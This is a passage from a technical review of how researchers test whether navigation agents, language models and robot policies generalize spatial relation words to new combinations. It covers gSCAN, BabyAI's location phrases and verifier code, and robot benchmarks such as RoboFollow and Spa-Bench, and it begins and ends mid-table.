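| II, red squares | 98.6% | 93% | 95% | 98% |
| III, new pair | 99.9% | 96% | 99% | 98% |
| IV, new target | 99.7% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| V, "north of" | 99.5% | 72% | 46% | 93% |
| VI, "south west of" | 96.5% | 61% | 17% | 90% |

New pairs and new targets no longer cause difficulty for any of these networks, and red squares cause very little. GroCoT's result on split II is the best evidence in this data against the idea that it learns a separate rule for each whole phrase. Nobody has published a separate score for items where a red square is the reference object, but GroCoT got 98.6% correct overall, so it can't have failed a large share of those items unless the split contains very few of them.

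Scores on V and VI, however, vary widely. The retrained networks were perfect on random test items in every run, but the plain transformer's score on V had a standard deviation of 26 points across runs. In their main comparison, Spilsbury and colleagues report 82% on V and 81% on VI for what appears to be the same kind of plain transformer, so the paper's two figures for VI differ by 64 points.

Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers choose which of the versions of a network saved during training to test. Sikarwar and colleagues kept the version that did best on a validation set containing a few examples from each held-out split, while Spilsbury and colleagues kept the one that did best on familiar kinds of items. The first method doesn't train the network on the held-out relations, but it does use them to pick a version that happens to handle them. The second is a closer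 test of whether an agent selected for its performance on familiar commands can handle new ones. GroCoT's design also differs from both retrained networks, so the selection method may not explain the whole gap.

A tester can avoid the problem by withholding two directions from training, such as "south east of" and "south west of", then choosing the version with the first and testing it with the second.

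More varied training may make results on V and VI more dependable. Spilsbury and colleagues had a language model rewrite the commands in more natural wording, and on this version one of the two retrained designs scored 90% on V and 89% on VI.

### Learning from generated demonstrations

DemoGen gives the network worked examples at test time. For each command, one model changes some of the words to produce related commands that could apply in the same scene. A second model, trained in the ordinary way, generates the actions for the 16 most plausible of these. The network then receives these 16 commands and their actions along with the original command. During training, Spilsbury and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which output symbol stood for which action, so the network had to use the examples to determine what the symbols meant.

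This helps with new directions, but the examples don't have to be generated. The network scored 97% on split V and 90% on split VI when the 16 examples were chosen from the training set for their similarity to the scene and command.

Neither method helps with the route to the south-west in gSCAN's split D, where DemoGen scored 3% and the retrieved examples 0%. The model that writes DemoGen's examples can't produce this route either, and only 24% of its examples for this split were correct. Even with examples chosen by a hand-written rule, which included correct routes to the same object, the network reached only 50%. Spilsbury and colleagues attribute this to the order of actions in the answer, which is two turns, a walk, one more turn in the same direction and another walk. Only 6% of the training data has this pattern under any relabelling of the actions.

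Their survey of specialised designs reports similar results for split D. A network whose structure follows the command's grammar scored 11.5%, one trained by an evolutionary algorithm scored 2.2%, and one made of separately trained modules scored 0%. Among the learned methods, updating the grid after every action still scores highest by a wide margin.

### Language models on the grid

One system has solved split D completely, but it didn't learn to navigate from demonstrations. In *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*, Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023) used GPT-3 only to translate each command into logical facts, such as the target's shape. A logic program then worked out the actions. The system scored 100% on all eight of the original gSCAN splits they tested. With a smaller version of GPT-3, it made 17 errors on the random split, all in the translation.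 This is a good engineering solution but weak evidence about generalization, because the program already contained the rules for moving in any direction.

Language models that had to produce the actions themselves did much worse. Spilsbury and colleagues found that ChatGPT, given a few examples, often invented actions. They also fine-tuned LLaMA 3, an open model from 2024, on text descriptions of the grids. Without worked examples it scored 1% even on split I, so it hadn't learned the task, and its other scores can't be used to judge how it handles new combinations. With DemoGen's examples it scored 95% on I, 65% on V and 71% on VI. In this experiment the examples could include the tested command with its answer, so the model may have copied some of its correct answers.

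These models are far weaker than current ones, and newer research on compositional generalization has mostly returned to text-only tests. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.6% on SCAN for a system trained on randomly generated grammars. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) uses SCAN and three other text data sets. The scores from 2022 to 2024 appear to be the latest for gSCAN's relational splits.

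A high score from a current language model on those splits would be hard to interpret. The splits keep "north of" and "red square" out of the training set, but both phrases appear many times in the internet text that such a model has already been trained on. Spilsbury and colleagues trained their main networks from scratch for this reason.

Invented words can give a model combinations it has not seen, even when its training history is unknown. In a small trial in 2022, Sikarwar and colleagues gave GPT-3 and Codex, a related model for writing code, 30 worked examples and asked where an object was in a three-by-three grid. When the grid was described in ordinary words, GPT-3 answered 65% of 20 questions correctly and Codex 95%. When the grid used nonsense words for colours and shapes, so that "red circle" in the question corresponded to "dax qon" in the grid, the scores fell to 30% and 25%.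 The same method would work for relations. A tester could replace "north of" with a made-up word, show it with some objects and ask about others.

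## Testing agents in BabyAI and other first-person worlds

An agent in gSCAN sees the whole grid from above, and "north" points the same way wherever the agent stands. BabyAI is also a grid world, but its agent sees only what lies ahead, and the meaning of its direction words depends on the agent's position and heading. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, created BabyAI to measure how much training an agent needs before it can follow commands. According to the notes on the original code, *BabyAI platform*, all the BabyAI worlds are now part of a library called Minigrid, and Mila no longer actively maintains the old version.

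### View and commands

A BabyAI world has one or more square rooms containing balls, boxes and keys in six colours. At every step, the agent receives the command and a seven-by-seven block of cells in front of it. Three numbers describe each cell: the type of object, its colour and, for a door, whether it is open, closed or locked. The agent can turn, move forward, pick things up, put them down, and open or close doors.

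A grammar, a fixed set of rules for building sentences, produces the commands. Farama Foundation's *Synth Loc*, the Minigrid documentation for one of the harder levels, lists four patterns: "go to", "pick up", "open" and "put … next to". Each object description can end with "in front of you", "behind you", "on your left" or "on your right", so a command can be as long as "put the red ball on your left next to the blue box behind you".

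BabyAI's location phrases use the agent itself as the reference object, so they can't show whether an agent understands "left of the red ball". The only relation between two other objects is "next to", which has no direction. BabyAI is still useful for testing relation words because the agent has to turn to see part of the room, and turning changes which words describe where objects are.

Researchers train agents in BabyAI by imitation learning, in which the agent copies demonstrations, or by reinforcement learning, in which it acts by trial and error and receives a reward only if it succeeds. The reward is 1 − 0.9 × *n*/*n*ₘₐₓ, where *n* is the number of steps the agent took and *n*ₘₐₓ is the step limit.

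### How the code checks a location phrase

Facebook's *modeling long term future*, a code repository for a reinforcement learning study, contains an early copy of BabyAI. Its verifier checks whether the agent has carried out the command. At the start of a mission, the verifier searches every cell of the grid, including those in other rooms, and lists the objects that fit the description. It uses the vector **v** from the agent's starting cell to the object, the direction **d**₁ that the agent initially faces, and a perpendicular direction **d**₂.

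| Phrase | Condition |
|---|---|
| "in front of you" | **v** · **d**₁ > 0 |
| "behind you" | **v** · **d**₁ < 0 |
| "on your right" | **v** · **d**₂ > 0 |
| "on your left" | **v** · **d**₂ < 0 |

The list then stays fixed, and a "pick up" mission succeeds when the agent picks up any object on it.

Each condition holds for half of the grid, so an object two cells ahead and one to the left is both "in front of you" and "on your left". An object straight ahead is neither left nor right, because its product with **d**₂ is zero.

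If **d**₁ is (*a*, *b*), the code sets **d**₂ to (−*b*, *a*). This expression gave the left-hand direction in the earlier formula for "left of", but it gives the right-hand direction here because BabyAI numbers its rows from the top. The second coordinate therefore increases towards the south instead of the north. A tester who copies the formula from one coordinate system to the other will swap every "left" and "right" label, but "in front" and "behind" will still be correct.

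The starting pose is the only sensible reference for these commands, because an agent in BabyAI picks up an object from the cell directly ahead of it. If the verifier used the agent's pose at pickup, every object it picked up would count as "in front of you" and none as behind it or to one side.

The early copy has an error that affects commands with several steps. When the agent finishes one step, the verifier makes a new list for the next, using the agent's current heading but its original starting cell. Suppose the agent started at column 3, row 3, facing east, and has just finished the first step at column 5, row 5, facing south. A ball at column 4, row 4 is on the agent's right from both poses, yet this code accepts it as the ball "on your left". Later versions may treat this case, and objects in other rooms, differently. Before using a location phrase in a test, a tester should place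 a few objects by hand and check which ones the installed version accepts.

### "Pick up the box behind you"

Suppose the agent stands at column 3, row 3 of a single room and faces east. Blue box A is at column 1, row 4, and blue box B is at column 5, row 2. The command is "pick up the blue box behind you", so the correct box is A. The agent can't see A at the start, but it can see B. As it turns, the descriptions of the boxes change:

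| Heading | Box A | Box B |
|---|---|---|
| East, at the start | behind, right | in front, left |
| South, after one right turn | in front, right | behind, left |
| West, after two right turns | in front, left | behind, right |

One right turn brings A into view, but B is then behind the agent. An agent that keeps applying "behind you" to its current pose will reject A and turn again to look for a box behind itself. It may pick up B or keep turning until time runs out.

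An agent without memory can't solve this reliably. A second mission could have the same room, command and starting cell, but with the agent facing south at the start. Its view and its compass heading, which Minigrid also provides, would then be the same as after one right turn in the first mission. The correct box is A in the first mission and B in the second, so a rule that uses only the current view, heading and command can't give the right answer in both. The agent has to remember which way it first faced and, if it starts walking before it has identified the box, where it started.

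The standard BabyAI agent's recurrent network can carry this information from one step to the next. Any network that evaluates the agent also needs memory, because the final view of an agent at a blue box looks the same whether the box was originally behind it or in front of it. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) trains agents with a reward model, a second network that learns to recognize successful behaviour. It notes that this model needs memory for PickupLoc, BabyAI's basic level for location phrases.

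An agent can therefore fail on "behind you" because it doesn't know the phrase, doesn't look for the box, or forgets its starting pose. To separate these causes, a tester can make the agent turn a full circle before it receives the command. The agent will then have seen both boxes and be facing east again, so "behind you" still means A. If it now succeeds, that suggests it had failed earlier because it didn't look for the box. To remove the need for memory, the tester can instead turn the agent around and give a command that fits the new pose, such as "pick up the blue box in front of you".

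Compass words offer another control. The early copy of BabyAI lists "west" and the other three directions in its vocabulary but doesn't use them in location phrases. If a tester added "west of you", an agent that receives its compass heading could find west after turning without remembering which way it first faced. A much better score on "west of you" than on "behind you" would suggest that the agent loses track of its starting heading.

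### Success by trial and error

A BabyAI mission ends only when the agent succeeds or runs out of time. If the agent picks up the wrong box, it can put it down and try another. A policy that ignores spatial relations can therefore get a high success rate, even in scenes where other objects look like the target.

In the smallest version of FourObjs, a level in the early copy, an agent could succeed without understanding the location phrase. The agent starts in a central room surrounded by four others, each containing an identical object, and only the location phrase indicates which one to pick up. But the agent has 500 steps, enough to search all four rooms and try each object. The extra steps would reduce the reward only mildly, from 0.96 for success after 20 steps to 0.82 after 100.

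Counting only the first object the agent picks up removes this problem, but chance accuracy is still above 25%. The smallest rooms have three-by-three cells of floor, and the code accepts anything to the agent's left as "on your left". The object in the left-hand room always qualifies, and the objects in the rooms ahead and behind each qualify a third of the time, when they lie in a column to the agent's left. On average, 1 + ⅓ + ⅓ = 1⅔ of the four objects fit the phrase, so a random first choice is right about 42% of the time.

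A tester can lower the success rate from guessing to 25% by placing four identical objects directly ahead of, behind, to the left of and to the right of the starting cell, so that each spatial phrase fits only one object. If the objects are on the diagonals, each phrase fits two, and the rate rises to 50%.

In "go to" missions, *Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning via Induced Model Sparsity* (2022) requires the agent to signal that it is done. Otherwise, the paper notes, an agent could ignore the command and visit every object until it succeeded. The current Minigrid documentation for SynthLoc lists a "done" action but marks it as unused, so a tester who wants this safeguard has to add it. For "pick up" missions, it is simpler to end the mission at the first pickup, as one of the early copy's debugging levels does.

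### What the standard scores measure

In the 2018 BabyAI paper, an agent succeeded in 99.4% of PickupLoc missions after training on a million demonstrations. To reach 99%, it needed between 204,000 and 241,000 demonstrations, or between 1.4 and 1.6 million episodes of reinforcement learning. An agent that had already learned GoToLocal, a level with commands such as "go to the red ball" and no location phrases, needed only 71,000 to 89,000 further demonstrations. This suggests that nearly two thirds of the original demonstrations taught abilities that GoToLocal also teaches, probably object words and navigation.

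Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2020), in *BabyAI 1.1*, made small changes to the agent's network and to how it represents the view. With a million demonstrations, the new agent scored 100% on PickupLoc, up from 99.4%. This was a single training run tested on 512 missions, so the improvement amounts to about three missions. However, the network changes alone considerably reduced the number of episodes that reinforcement learning needed to reach 99%, from an average of 1.8 million to 710,000 over ten runs of each design.

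With fewer demonstrations, PickupLoc was clearly harder for the new agent than GoToLocal:

| Demonstrations | GoToLocal | PickupLoc |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 84.2% | 60.3% |
| 10,000 | 94.2% | 74.9% |
| 50,000 | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| 500,000 | 100% | 99.8% |

Location phrases probably explain some of the gap, but the levels also differ in the action they require. Hui and colleagues report one score for the whole level, which doesn't show whether "behind you" took longer to learn than "in front of you".

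Even a perfect score on PickupLoc is weak evidence that an agent can handle new combinations, because the same generator produces the training and test missions. The test repeats commands from training, even if the rooms are new. Six colours, three object types and four location phrases give only 72 combinations. If just 100,000 of a million training demonstrations specified a colour, an object type and a location, each combination would appear about 1,400 times on average.

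The location phrase also isn't always present. *iclr19 levels*, a list of BabyAI's levels, says that the target object in PickupLoc "may be" described by its location. Even when the phrase is present, the agent may not need it. In the early copy, the routine that adds random distractors never repeats a combination of colour and type, so a room filled this way contains at most one red box, and an agent told to pick up "the red box behind you" can ignore "behind you". Before reporting a PickupLoc score as evidence about relations, researchers should count the missions that contain another object that fits the rest of the description but is outside the stated location.

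### Holding out combinations of colour, object and location

A tester can turn PickupLoc into a test of new combinations by removing some of the 72 from the training commands. In this arrangement, each object loses one phrase:

| | Ball | Box | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | in front | right | behind |
| **Green** | right | behind | left |
| **Blue** | behind | left | in front |
| **Purple** | left | in front | right |
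| **Yellow** | in front | right | behind |
| **Grey** | right | behind | left |

The agent never receives the command "pick up the blue ball behind you" during training, but it learns to pick up blue balls in front of it and on either side, and blue boxes behind it. The split removes 18 combinations of object and location phrase from training, a quarter of the total. Each object still appears with three of the four phrases, and each phrase with at least 13 objects, so all the words remain common in training.

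An agent with a separate rule for each whole phrase would fail the held-out commands, but one that had learned "behind you" separately for each colour could pass, because it would have practised with blue boxes and blue keys. A harder split removes "behind you" from the commands for all six keys, so the agent has to apply the phrase to a type of object it has never heard described that way. The tester can also vary how many objects appear with "behind you" in training, as with the number of partners in SQOOP.

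The split makes only the sentence new. In ordinary rooms, a blue ball behind the agent may also be on its left, so the agent can still learn to fetch it from there when told to "pick up the blue ball on your left". To make the arrangement new too, the tester must remove training missions in which the target is a blue ball anywhere behind the agent. A failure on that split is harder to interpret, because it may come from the unfamiliar search rather than the unfamiliar phrase.

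*Inductive Biases for Zero-shot Systematic Generalization in Language-informed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closest to this design. It defines systematic splits for four BabyAI levels, including PickupLoc, which combines colour, type and location, and PutNextLocal, in which the agent puts one object next to another. A command such as "put the red ball next to the blue box" involves two objects, so a tester can withhold that pair from training, as in gSCAN's relational splits.

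Other studies have used BabyAI to test new combinations without location phrases. *Learning Planning Abstractions from Language* (2024) withheld everything involving a red key during training, then tested the agent on goals that required one. In a separate test of longer tasks, it trained the agent on tasks of at most three high-level actions and tested it on tasks that needed at least five. The separation matters because an agent that can combine "red" and "key" may still fail if the combination appears only in an unusually long mission.

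New combinations of type and colour are easier in BabyAI than they would be in camera images because each cell stores type and colour as separate numbers. No number in a cell encodes "left" or "behind", so the agent has to infer the direction from where the cell lies in its view and how it has turned since the start. A good result on unseen colours and types is therefore weak evidence that the same agent would handle unseen locations.

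### How a first-person view affects generalization

An agent's viewpoint can make new combinations easier to handle. Hill and colleagues trained an agent to lift and place objects in a simulated 3D room. It carried out new commands significantly better when its view moved with it than when it had a fixed view of the whole scene. The variety of what the agent saw during training also affected how well it generalized.

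A plausible reason a moving view helps is that it makes picking up different objects look similar. From a fixed overhead camera, picking up a ball in one corner looks different from picking up a box in the opposite corner. In a first-person view, both objects are directly in front of the agent when it picks them up, so what it learned about the last few steps towards a ball can apply to a box without much change.

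For location phrases, this advantage should be greatest at the start of a mission. "On your left" then always means the left side of the view, whatever the object and wherever the agent stands in the room. Once the agent turns, this no longer holds, and the agent has to rely on memory. Hill and colleagues didn't test this, since their new commands combined verbs or "not" with objects.

They emphasize that their agent was far from fully systematic, but suggest that strong generalization may emerge when an agent learns in a rich environment instead of a simple, abstract one. If so, the same kind of network that fails in BabyAI might still succeed in a more realistic world. Testers interested in robots should repeat the test in that world with the same held-out phrases.

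In a 3D world, the agent can also face any direction instead of only four, so an object exactly on its left may be slightly forward of left after a turn of a few degrees. The tester has to either record the agent's exact heading when the command is given or specify a heading in the command, as in "face the window, then pick up the box on your left". Specifying the heading tests the same phrase with less demand on memory, but the agent has to find the window first.

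### Language models in BabyAI

Language-model agents usually receive BabyAI's rooms as text, which can state spatial relations the agent would otherwise have to work out. In transcripts from *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (2026), an observation describes a grey box as "3 steps in front of you and 1 steps to your left". If a command refers to the box "on your left", the model only has to match the word "left" in the command and the description, because the program that wrote the description has already worked out the direction.

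The model can't follow "behind you" as easily by matching words, because these observations list the objects in front of the agent. It has to turn, and the program then describes every visible object from the new heading. After a left turn, a grey box that was three steps ahead and one to the left is one step ahead and three to the right. Earlier observations usually remain in the model's input, so it doesn't need to store them in a small recurrent memory, but it still has to work out how each turn changes the descriptions.

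*LLM-BabyBench* (2025) removes the need to explore by describing the whole grid. Its dataset covers 16 BabyAI levels and gives object coordinates and the agent's compass heading, so a model that reads "on your left" has to calculate the direction from these. Such a description should state which way the rows are numbered, because a model that wrongly assumes row numbers increase towards the north will confuse left with right when the agent faces east or west, and front with behind when the agent faces north or south.

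The benchmark tests whether models can predict the results of actions, plan a sequence of actions and break a mission into subgoals. The strongest models tested accurately predicted how actions would change the grid but couldn't plan reliably. Their single-attempt success rate fell sharply as the required plan grew longer. On long missions, they still interpreted the command correctly but could no longer list all the subgoals. Their unfinished lists saved little work for the conventional program that completed them.

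These results concern plan length rather than particular relations, so they don't show whether the models understood "left" better than "behind". They do suggest testing relations on levels with short missions, such as PickupLoc. In the demonstrations that Hui and colleagues used, a PickupLoc mission took about six steps on average, compared with 48 for SynthLoc and 84 for BossLevel, the hardest level. A language model may fail a SynthLoc mission because the plan is long, but this is a much less likely explanation for a failure on PickupLoc.

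A tester can measure how much the text helps by presenting the same PickupLoc missions with direction words, with coordinates and a heading, and as images of the agent's view, then scoring each location phrase separately. If a model succeeds with direction words but fails with coordinates, it can match the phrase but can't calculate the direction.

As with gSCAN, testing a language model on new combinations requires invented words. For example, the demonstrations could use a made-up phrase for "behind you" with balls and boxes, and the test could then use it with keys. The demonstrations need target objects directly behind the agent and lookalikes in front of it and to its left and right. If every target is also to the agent's right, the model could reasonably learn that the phrase means "on your right".

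## Tests on robot-control models

A BabyAI agent picks up whatever is in the cell ahead with a single action, but a robot arm has to reach the object, close its gripper in the right place, lift, carry and let go, and it can fail at any of these steps after choosing the right object. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) reports that under two policies, OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B, the gripper moved to roughly the right location about 80% of the time, but small misalignments, in one task of less than a centimetre, made the grasp fail. A test that counts only finished tasks would not distinguish these failures from failures to understand the command.

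Robot tests of relation words use held-out commands that need only familiar movements, and they record which object the robot moved toward. The combinations are less strictly new than in gSCAN, because a vision-language-action model has usually been trained on internet text and images before it is trained on robot data. A phrase such as "left of the red ball" is then new only relative to the robot training.

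### RoboFollow's spatial scene

RoboFollow (Guo et al., September 2026) has the most detailed test of this kind. A simulated two-armed robot faces a table with a red ball, a green ball, a red cylinder and several blocks that look alike. The arrangement below, shown from the camera's viewpoint, fits the commands and object swaps that the researchers list. The letters are only labels for the reader.

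| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Far** | red ball | block Q | red cylinder |
| **Near** | block P | green ball | block R |

Training covers 16 tasks in this one layout, with 50 demonstrations each. Four tasks only ask the robot to pick up a block with a named arm, such as the block "to the right of the red ball". The other twelve add a destination, such as "and place it behind the red cylinder". Each block can be described in two ways, but the training commands use only one of them:

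| Block | Description in training | Description kept out of training |
|---|---|---|
| P | left of the green ball | in front of the red ball |
| Q | right of the red ball | left of the red cylinder |
| R | in front of the red cylinder | right of the green ball |

The phrases in the last column don't occur as destinations either, but their parts do. The robot learns to put blocks behind the red cylinder and to the right of it, and it encounters "left of" with both balls.

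The test has four levels. L0 repeats the training conditions, L1 moves the objects but keeps the sentence, L2 keeps the layout but uses a new phrase, and L3 changes both. Guo and colleagues give an example of each:

| Level | Layout | Block to pick up | Correct block |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | as in training | right of the red ball | Q |
| L1 | balls swapped | right of the red ball | R |
| L2 | as in training | left of the red cylinder | Q |
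| L3 | balls swapped | right of the green ball | Q |

All the correct movements occur somewhere in training, so an unfamiliar reach can't explain a failure.

The robot is scored separately on intent and execution. It earns intent credit for going to the right block and the right destination, even if it drops the block, and loses credit for handling a wrong block, even if the final arrangement looks right. The execution score measures whether the robot completes the grasp and the placement. A finishing stage, worth 20% of the score, requires the robot to stop once it has done the task.

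### Intent scores from L0 to L3

The researchers trained nine policies on all four RoboFollow scenes and obtained these intent scores on the spatial scene. Motus and FastWAM are world-action models, and the others are vision-language-action models.

| Policy | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.1% | 45.5% | 58.0% | 44.9% |
| π0 | 98.2% | 0.0% | 4.1% | 15.7% |
| ACoT-VLA | 100.0% | 8.7% | 60.9% | 48.0% |
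| FastWAM | 83.1% | 0.0% | 13.0% | 41.9% |
| Lingbot-VLA | 80.9% | 0.0% | 24.2% | 46.4% |
| X-VLA | 76.7% | 0.0% | 24.2% | 45.7% |
| Motus | 73.4% | 11.3% | 26.9% | 29.8% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 71.4% | 0.0% | 24.0% | 36.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 9.8% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| π0.5, blank instruction | 16.0% | 0.5% | 16.6% | 17.4% |

OpenVLA-OFT never learned the training tasks, so its other scores are uninformative. π0.5's execution score stayed within two points of its intent score at every level. The model nearly always completed the task when it chose correctly, so it lost points mainly by choosing wrongly.

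The blank instruction lowered π0.5 from 99.1% to 16.0% at L0, which confirms that it relied on the instruction to select the task. At L3, π0 scores no better than π0.5 does with a blank instruction. But a policy that ignored only the spatial relation would still pick up a block, and would choose the right one of three about a third of the time, so the blank-instruction score is not the floor for such a policy. Guo and colleagues don't report a score for one, and the intent score also gives partial credit, so it is hard to say how far above guessing 45.5% is.

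FastWAM, Lingbot-VLA and X-VLA scored zero at L1 but between 42% and 46% at L3, even though L3 changes both the scene and the sentence and so should be at least as hard. A shortcut probably explains this. In the training commands, the block "right of" something was always Q, the one "left of" something was always P, and the one "in front of" something was always R. An agent that memorized these three spots and ignored the reference object would fail the L1 and L2 examples but pass the L3 example, because the swap puts the green ball where the red one used to be. A good L3 score is therefore weak evidence that a model understands spatial relations.

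L2 is more informative. In its example, "left of" alone points to block P and "red cylinder" alone points to block R, while the whole phrase points to Q. If the other L2 commands follow this pattern, the scores of π0.5 and ACoT-VLA suggest that both could combine a known relation with a known object at least sometimes.

ACoT-VLA scored only 8.7% at L1, even though it had followed the same sentence perfectly in training. A familiar sentence seems to trigger the movement learned with it, whereas a new sentence has no learned movement to trigger. Object swaps are therefore hardest for an agent that has memorized movements, although they require the least generalization from one that has learned the relation.

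High scores on a simulator's standard tasks don't show whether a model can apply spatial relations to new object combinations. Sun, Pei and colleagues (2026) report in *Riemann-1.0* that a world-action model scored 94.3% on RoboTwin 2.0, the simulator on which RoboFollow is built. None of the paper's headline results comes from a test with swapped objects or held-out phrases.

### What a single training layout can explain

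All 800 demonstrations for the spatial scene use one layout, with shifts of only a centimetre or two. The collapse at L1 may therefore be due more to the training data than to a limit of the model class. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test more varied layouts and that broader data might help.

Other results support this reading. The policy that failed on every new pairing of object and region in the test by Emukpere and colleagues had also trained with only small shifts in position. π0 doesn't always depend on memorized positions. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, it succeeded in 85% of 50 trials at cleaning up a dish after the testers randomized the positions of familiar objects, compared with 87% under the original conditions, though this task has no relation word to interpret.

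The single training layout can't be the whole explanation, though. RoboFollow's object-attribute scene, with cubes, cylinders and bowls of different colours and sizes, also has one training layout and the same small shifts, yet π0 scored 77.5% at L1 there, against 0.0% in the spatial scene. Before this training, π0 had probably learned colours and shapes well enough to find a red cube wherever it stood, but hadn't learned "right of" as well. RoboFollow's demonstrations also can't explain the gap between π0 and π0.5 at L1 of the spatial scene, because they were the same for both models. The collapse therefore seems to require both narrow data and a model that hasn't already learned the relation well.

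Guo and colleagues did vary other parts of the training, using π0.5 and the object-attribute scene:

| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 → 50 demonstrations per task | 88.4 → 93.6% | 69.8 → 75.7% | 33.5 → 37.8% | 39.8 → 45.8% |
| 1 → 5 wordings of each command | 93.1 → 93.1% | 72.8 → 79.0% | 31.6 → 32.0% | 41.5 → 53.0% |
| 2,000 → 6,000 training steps | 86.4 → 93.6% | 79.2 → 75.7% | 31.5 → 37.8% | 38.9 → 45.8% |

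More demonstrations raised scores slightly at every level. Longer training raised the score at L0 and slightly lowered it at L1, which would fit a stronger link between familiar sentences and fixed positions. But it also raised the score at L3, where the objects move as well. None of the changes came close to closing the gap between L0 and L2.

The missing experiment would keep the total number of demonstrations fixed, spread them over one, two, five or ten layouts, and test on layouts that are in none of the training sets. If L1 scores rose steeply with the number of layouts, the lack of variety in the training data would explain the low scores. Adding RoboFollow's own L1 layouts to the training set wouldn't settle this, because L1 would then no longer test new layouts.

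The researchers also ran a small test of π0.5 on a real robot. The model succeeded in 20 of 40 trials with training commands and 6 of 40 with held-out commands, such as "pick up the red cube". The two sets contain different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. In both sets, only the stacking commands related one object to another.

### Drawing one object to the left of another

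*BURGER*, the drawing benchmark from October 2026, seems to show the opposite, because policies from the π family drew pairs of objects that they had never drawn together in training, such as a cup to the left of an apple.

The evidence for this is thin. The protocol calls for ten drawings per task, but *BURGER* gives no success rate for unseen pairs and no count of the pairs it tried. It shows example drawings, which establish that the policies can do this but not how often they do. The two tests also differ in most other respects:

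| | RoboFollow, spatial scene | *BURGER* |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the relation | Picks out one of several similar blocks, and often gives a destination | Says where to draw |
| Starting scene in training | One layout, shifted by 1–2 cm | A blank canvas |
| Coverage | 16 commands with three reference objects | 150 two-object commands drawn from 100 kinds of object |
| Demonstrations | 50 per command | 100 per command, with varied shapes and stroke orders |
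| Scoring | Stage by stage, with a loss of credit for wrong blocks | Likeness of each object, with a penalty for the wrong order |
| Result on new combinations | 58.0% intent at L2 for π0.5 | Example drawings |

The variety of the demonstrations probably matters a great deal. When similar movements are grouped together, the demonstrations show about seven distinct ways of carrying out each *BURGER* command, compared with about one in LIBERO. A policy can't succeed by memorizing one movement per sentence when each sentence comes with a hundred different drawings. The variety of object pairs is more limited. The 100 horizontal commands put 42 different objects on the left, so each of these has only two or three partners on average.

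Drawing on a blank canvas also lets a policy use the fixed-place rule as a shortcut. The policy can satisfy every "left of" command by putting the first-named object in the left half of the canvas and the second in the right half, without comparing their positions. All the horizontal training commands use "left", so the policy only has to distinguish "left of" from "over" and "under". The results are good evidence that the policies can put new pairs of objects into a familiar arrangement. They don't conflict with the failures at L1, because the drawing test has no equivalent of moving the red ball.

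A tester could add that step by starting with an apple already drawn near the right edge, or near the left edge with just enough room for a cup beside it, and asking for a cup to the apple's left. The apparatus seems capable of this, because a policy on a real robot added the missing handle to a half-drawn cup and did not redraw a bicycle wheel that a person had already drawn.

### Held-out pairs on a real arm

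*Spa-Bench* (Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias, 2026) gives counts for a similar test. In one of its six tasks, a small robot arm follows commands such as "place the green pen to the left of the red block". Training used six pairs of objects and four directions (left, right, front and behind) but withheld all four directions for the green pen and the red block. The robot did practise moving the pen to the block, but under commands that gave no direction, such as "place the green pen next to the red block".

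A trial counts as a success if the pen ends within three inches of the block and within 45° of the stated direction, as seen from the robot's side. The fixed camera faces the robot, so the robot's left is on the right of the picture. A policy that relied on the usual meaning of "left" in captioned photographs would choose the wrong side.

| Policy | Pairs from training | Withheld pair | Withheld pair, no direction in the command |
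|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7, language model frozen | 14 of 20 | 39 of 50 | 17 of 20 |
| π0.5 | 13 of 20 | 36 of 50 | 18 of 20 |
| MolmoAct2 | 16 of 20 | 25 of 50 | 17 of 20 |

GR00T and π0.5 did at least as well on the withheld pair as on familiar ones. With 20 trials, an observed success rate of 65% is compatible with a true rate of about 43% to 82%, so the small improvement could easily be chance, but a collapse like π0's in RoboFollow would have been obvious. A policy that put the pen near the block on a random side would succeed about a quarter of the time, and all three models did much better. MolmoAct2's success rate fell by 30 points, probably a real drop. In 32 of the 39 failures by MolmoAct2 and π0.5, the robot went for the right object but put it in the wrong place.

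These results are the best reason to doubt the claim that robot policies in general can't apply directions to new pairs. However, they concern withheld pairs, the easiest kind of new phrase, which gSCAN's networks also handled with no drop in performance.

A further control weakens the result. Tien-Smith and colleagues set up 20 scenes in which the two objects were already close together but in the wrong relation, so the robot had to correct them. The three policies succeeded in one, three and one of these trials, respectively. When the relation already held and the right response was to do nothing, they succeeded in 15 to 19 of 20. They seem to have treated the task as finished whenever the two objects were close together, regardless of the command. A policy can therefore choose the correct side when it carries an object across the table and still not check whether the relation holds.

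Another task in Spa-Bench uses a relation to choose between lookalikes, as in "put the crushed soda can closest to the airplane toy in the bowl". This split is stricter because training never used "closest" to pick out a can, "furthest" to pick out a toy plane or "in between" to pick out a pencil sharpener, though it used each relation with other objects. π0.5's success rate fell from 80% (16 of 20) on familiar combinations to 36% (18 of 50) on withheld ones. GR00T's fell from 60% (12 of 20) to 54% (27 of 50), and MolmoAct2's from 75% (15 of 20) to 68% (34 of 50).

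Part of π0.5's loss may come from difficulty handling the objects, since it succeeded only 13 of 20 times when the command named the target directly. Which task is harder also differs among the three policies, and a single score for "spatial understanding" would have hidden this difference. MolmoAct2 lost most on directions and little here, while π0.5 showed the reverse pattern.

### A better backbone did not produce a better policy

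One possible remedy is to build the policy on a vision-language model that understands scenes better. Guo and colleagues wrote 20 questions about the object-attribute scene, such as what is behind the blue cube and what colour the rightmost cylinder is. The model inside π0.5 answered three correctly after training on RoboFollow, while Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer model, answered 19 correctly.

They then attached an action-generating network to Qwen3-VL-4B and trained the combination on the same scene. The resulting policy did worse than π0.5 at every level:

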